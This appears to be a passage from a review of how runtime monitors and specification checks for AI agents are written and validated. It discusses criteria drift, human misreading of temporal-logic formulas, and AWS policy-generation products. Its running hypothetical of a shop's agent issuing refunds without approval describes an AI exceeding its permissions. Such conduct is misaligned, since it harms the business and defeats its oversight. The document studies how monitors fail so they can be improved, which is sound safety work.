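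Ten interviews can show that these difficulties exist, but not how common they are. The researchers also asked contacts at each company to suggest interviewees, and they relied on what people said about their work, not on project records. Language models have improved much since then and can now suggest conditions to check, but someone still has to decide which ones are right.

### What people monitor in practice

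In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 academic publications and 36 other sources, such as blogs and white papers. They found four main things that people monitor: data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use (including fairness and privacy). Model performance and drift receive much more attention than responsible use, and have more mature tools.

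Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or predictions. Engineers often monitor it as a substitute for accuracy because they rarely know the right answers while a system is running. A drift monitor is also easy to set up without a specification, since it only compares new data with old. But like a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, it doesn't check whether the system meets a requirement, so it would probably miss an unapproved refund of an ordinary order.

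Naveed and colleagues report that automated and customisable monitoring tools are scarce, and that the literature often overlooks practitioners' difficulties. Their review covers published work, which may not reflect what companies run.

### Criteria that change during grading

People who can state their criteria may still change them after seeing some results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit. The developer edits the criteria, and GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each one, as Python code or as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match those marks.

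The researchers first tested EvalGen on outputs they had graded themselves. On 100 product descriptions, its four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, compared with 49% for nine checks from SPADE, a fully automated tool. But both sets also rejected 39% of the good descriptions. On 84 outputs from a medical task, both tools caught only a third of the bad ones. The researchers both graded the outputs and chose EvalGen's criteria, which probably gave it an advantage over SPADE.

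They then watched nine developers use the tool, for up to 40 minutes each, to check GPT-3.5-Turbo's lists of well-known people and things mentioned in 100 tweets. Eight were pleased with the suggested criteria. However, five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every item on a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they wanted to accept those where most items were. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

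Developers also meant different things by the same words. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" completely, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. GPT-4 gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it suited only the second. When asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the final checks matched their grades, four developers answered 5 or 6, one answered 4, and four answered 3 or lower.

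Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the evaluation criteria before people judge outputs. This challenges the assumption in most work on generated checks that the specification exists before the evaluation. If the specification changes while people are grading, a check that matches an earlier version may not match a later one.

How much damage this does depends on the type of change. A developer who adds a criterion after seeing a new fault improves an incomplete specification and can regrade the earlier outputs. Relaxing "all" to "most" because of what the model tends to produce is more worrying, because the standard then depends on the model under test. A second model might lead the developer to relax the standard differently, and the two models' scores would no longer be comparable. With a safety rule, the shop could decide that approval is optional because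 its agent so often issues refunds without it.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, though. The nine developers were volunteers who answered a Twitter post, and even if they had been a random sample, the true share of developers whose criteria drift could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 86%. Most were grading a task that the researchers had given them, so they had little reason to hold settled views about it. Criteria for "handle complaints fairly" seem much more likely to drift than criteria for a refund rule that a shop has had for years, since the shop probably knows what it wants from that rule.

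A team can reduce the problem by grading a sample of outputs before writing the specification, then keeping the specification fixed while measuring performance on new outputs. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

### Reviewing a generated formula

If a language model translates a requirement into temporal logic, someone has to confirm that the formula is right. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying how well people understand LTL after a research talk in which nobody noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to it. They developed questions with 90 students, then tested three more groups who had all learned some LTL:

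| Group | People | Errors in translating LTL to English | Errors in translating English to LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (2021) | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers (2021) | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students (2022) | 11 | 24% | 47% |

Reviewers of generated formulas only have to read them, which is easier than writing them. But the researchers themselves misread about one formula in seven, even though the formulas were short.

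Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 confused "until" with "weak until" when reading formulas. Students with this misconception would probably accept ¬refund U approval as a translation of the shop's refund rule, which needs "weak until".

Some people also misunderstand "eventually". When asked to write that a light is on in exactly one state, they wrote that eventually the light is on and then stays off forever. If the shop wanted exactly one refund per conversation, the same mistake would produce F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund), which permits ten refunds as long as the agent stops after the tenth. A correct formula is ¬refund U (refund ∧ X G ¬refund), which also rules out refunds before the last one. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made errors of this type, and a reviewer with the same misconception might well approve the wrong formula.

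These error rates come from students on one university course and from researchers who answered only three reading questions each. None of the participants had a tool for testing what a formula meant. Reviewers at a company could use such a tool, but they might also face longer formulas.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can judge if a specification is valid. They showed 62 people formulas in signal temporal logic that constrained a team of robots in a game of capture the flag. For each formula, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%.

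Participants tended to approve the specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Replacing the symbols with English text made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Deciding whether every possible plan wins is harder than comparing a formula with a sentence, so the 45% doesn't predict how many bad translations a reviewer would miss. The tendency to approve is still a concern, because reviews are meant to catch wrong formulas. Training may not fix this quickly. In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, in which people work through the material instead of only reading it. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who used active learning,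 people who also received feedback, and people who had neither.

Siu and colleagues suggest offering reviewers several specifications to choose from, or showing example runs next to the formula. Examples seem especially useful for the shop, because a supervisor who can't read the formula for "exactly one refund" can still see that a run with two refunds should fail.

### Products that generate rules from plain language

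Companies can already buy tools that generate rules. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against rules in Cedar, the language used in the hospital study. Customers can describe the rules in plain English. According to AWS, the service then generates candidate rules, validates them against the definitions of the agent's tools, and uses automated reasoning to check safety conditions.

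AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example of a sentence that allows a user called "refund-agent" to process refunds below 500 dollars. The service turns this sentence into a Cedar rule that checks the username and compares the amount with 500. AWS tells customers to specify who may do what and when, to replace phrases such as "when the amount is reasonable" with a number, and to check that the generated rule matches their requirements. Customers therefore have to resolve most of the ambiguity before generation starts.

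The guide's list of common mistakes includes one that a generator can't detect from the author's sentence alone. The author writes that certain users can update insurance coverage but forgets to add that the policy must be active. The sentence is clear and the generated rule may match it, but the rule lets those users do more than the author intended.

Cedar can't enforce the shop's rule "no refund before approval" by itself, because it has no memory of earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an extension for rules like this one, covering prerequisites, the order of tool calls and cumulative effects. The rules are written in an open-source language called Dogwood. AWS recommends testing a policy by having the service log its verdicts without enforcing them. Like a replay, this would reveal false alarms before they block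 real refunds, but it wouldn't show how the agent reacts to a denial.

A second product, Automated Reasoning checks, tests whether a language model's answers agree with a policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that the policy contains logical rules and a list of variables. A language model translates each answer into this logic. AWS tells customers to test the rules with generated scenarios and the translation with questions and answers. Testing the two separately helps customers work out which one caused a wrong verdict.

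In a scenario test, the customer sees a set of values for the variables and decides whether that situation should be possible. The shop might see "refund issued, no approval" and reject it, without reading a formula. AWS first shows the scenarios most likely to be wrong. These tests resemble the example runs that Siu and colleagues suggest, but the service generates only situations that the rules allow, so the customer never sees those that an over-strict rule wrongly forbids. This could matter because over-strict checks were common in *SpecGuardBench*.

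Test questions and answers could expose an overly strict rule. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes a feature that also generates these, from the same document as the policy. This saves work, but the shop should add its own tests for cases the document omits.

AWS advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy for its Automated Reasoning checks. This figure is a best case, not an average, and it doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

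### Reports from users

There is little outside reporting on these products. In December 2025, a developer at the Japanese IT company Classmethod briefly tried a preview of the Cedar service with a simple request, to let an agent view orders but not create or change them. The service produced one rule that permitted viewing and another that forbade the rest. In Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the developer calls the feature convenient for first drafts but is unsure how much it can handle.

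No independent study appears to have followed several teams using generated monitors for months and counted missed violations, false alarms and hours of maintenance. Microsoft's expert review of ASSERT examined generated datasets, not their use over time, and Shankar and colleagues did not study deployment. Asking users whether they are satisfied would not fill the gap, because a shop that never finds out about its unapproved refunds will report that its monitor works well.

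Some developers who tried EvalGen worried about maintaining the checks. One asked whether keeping them up to date would mean repeating the entire process.
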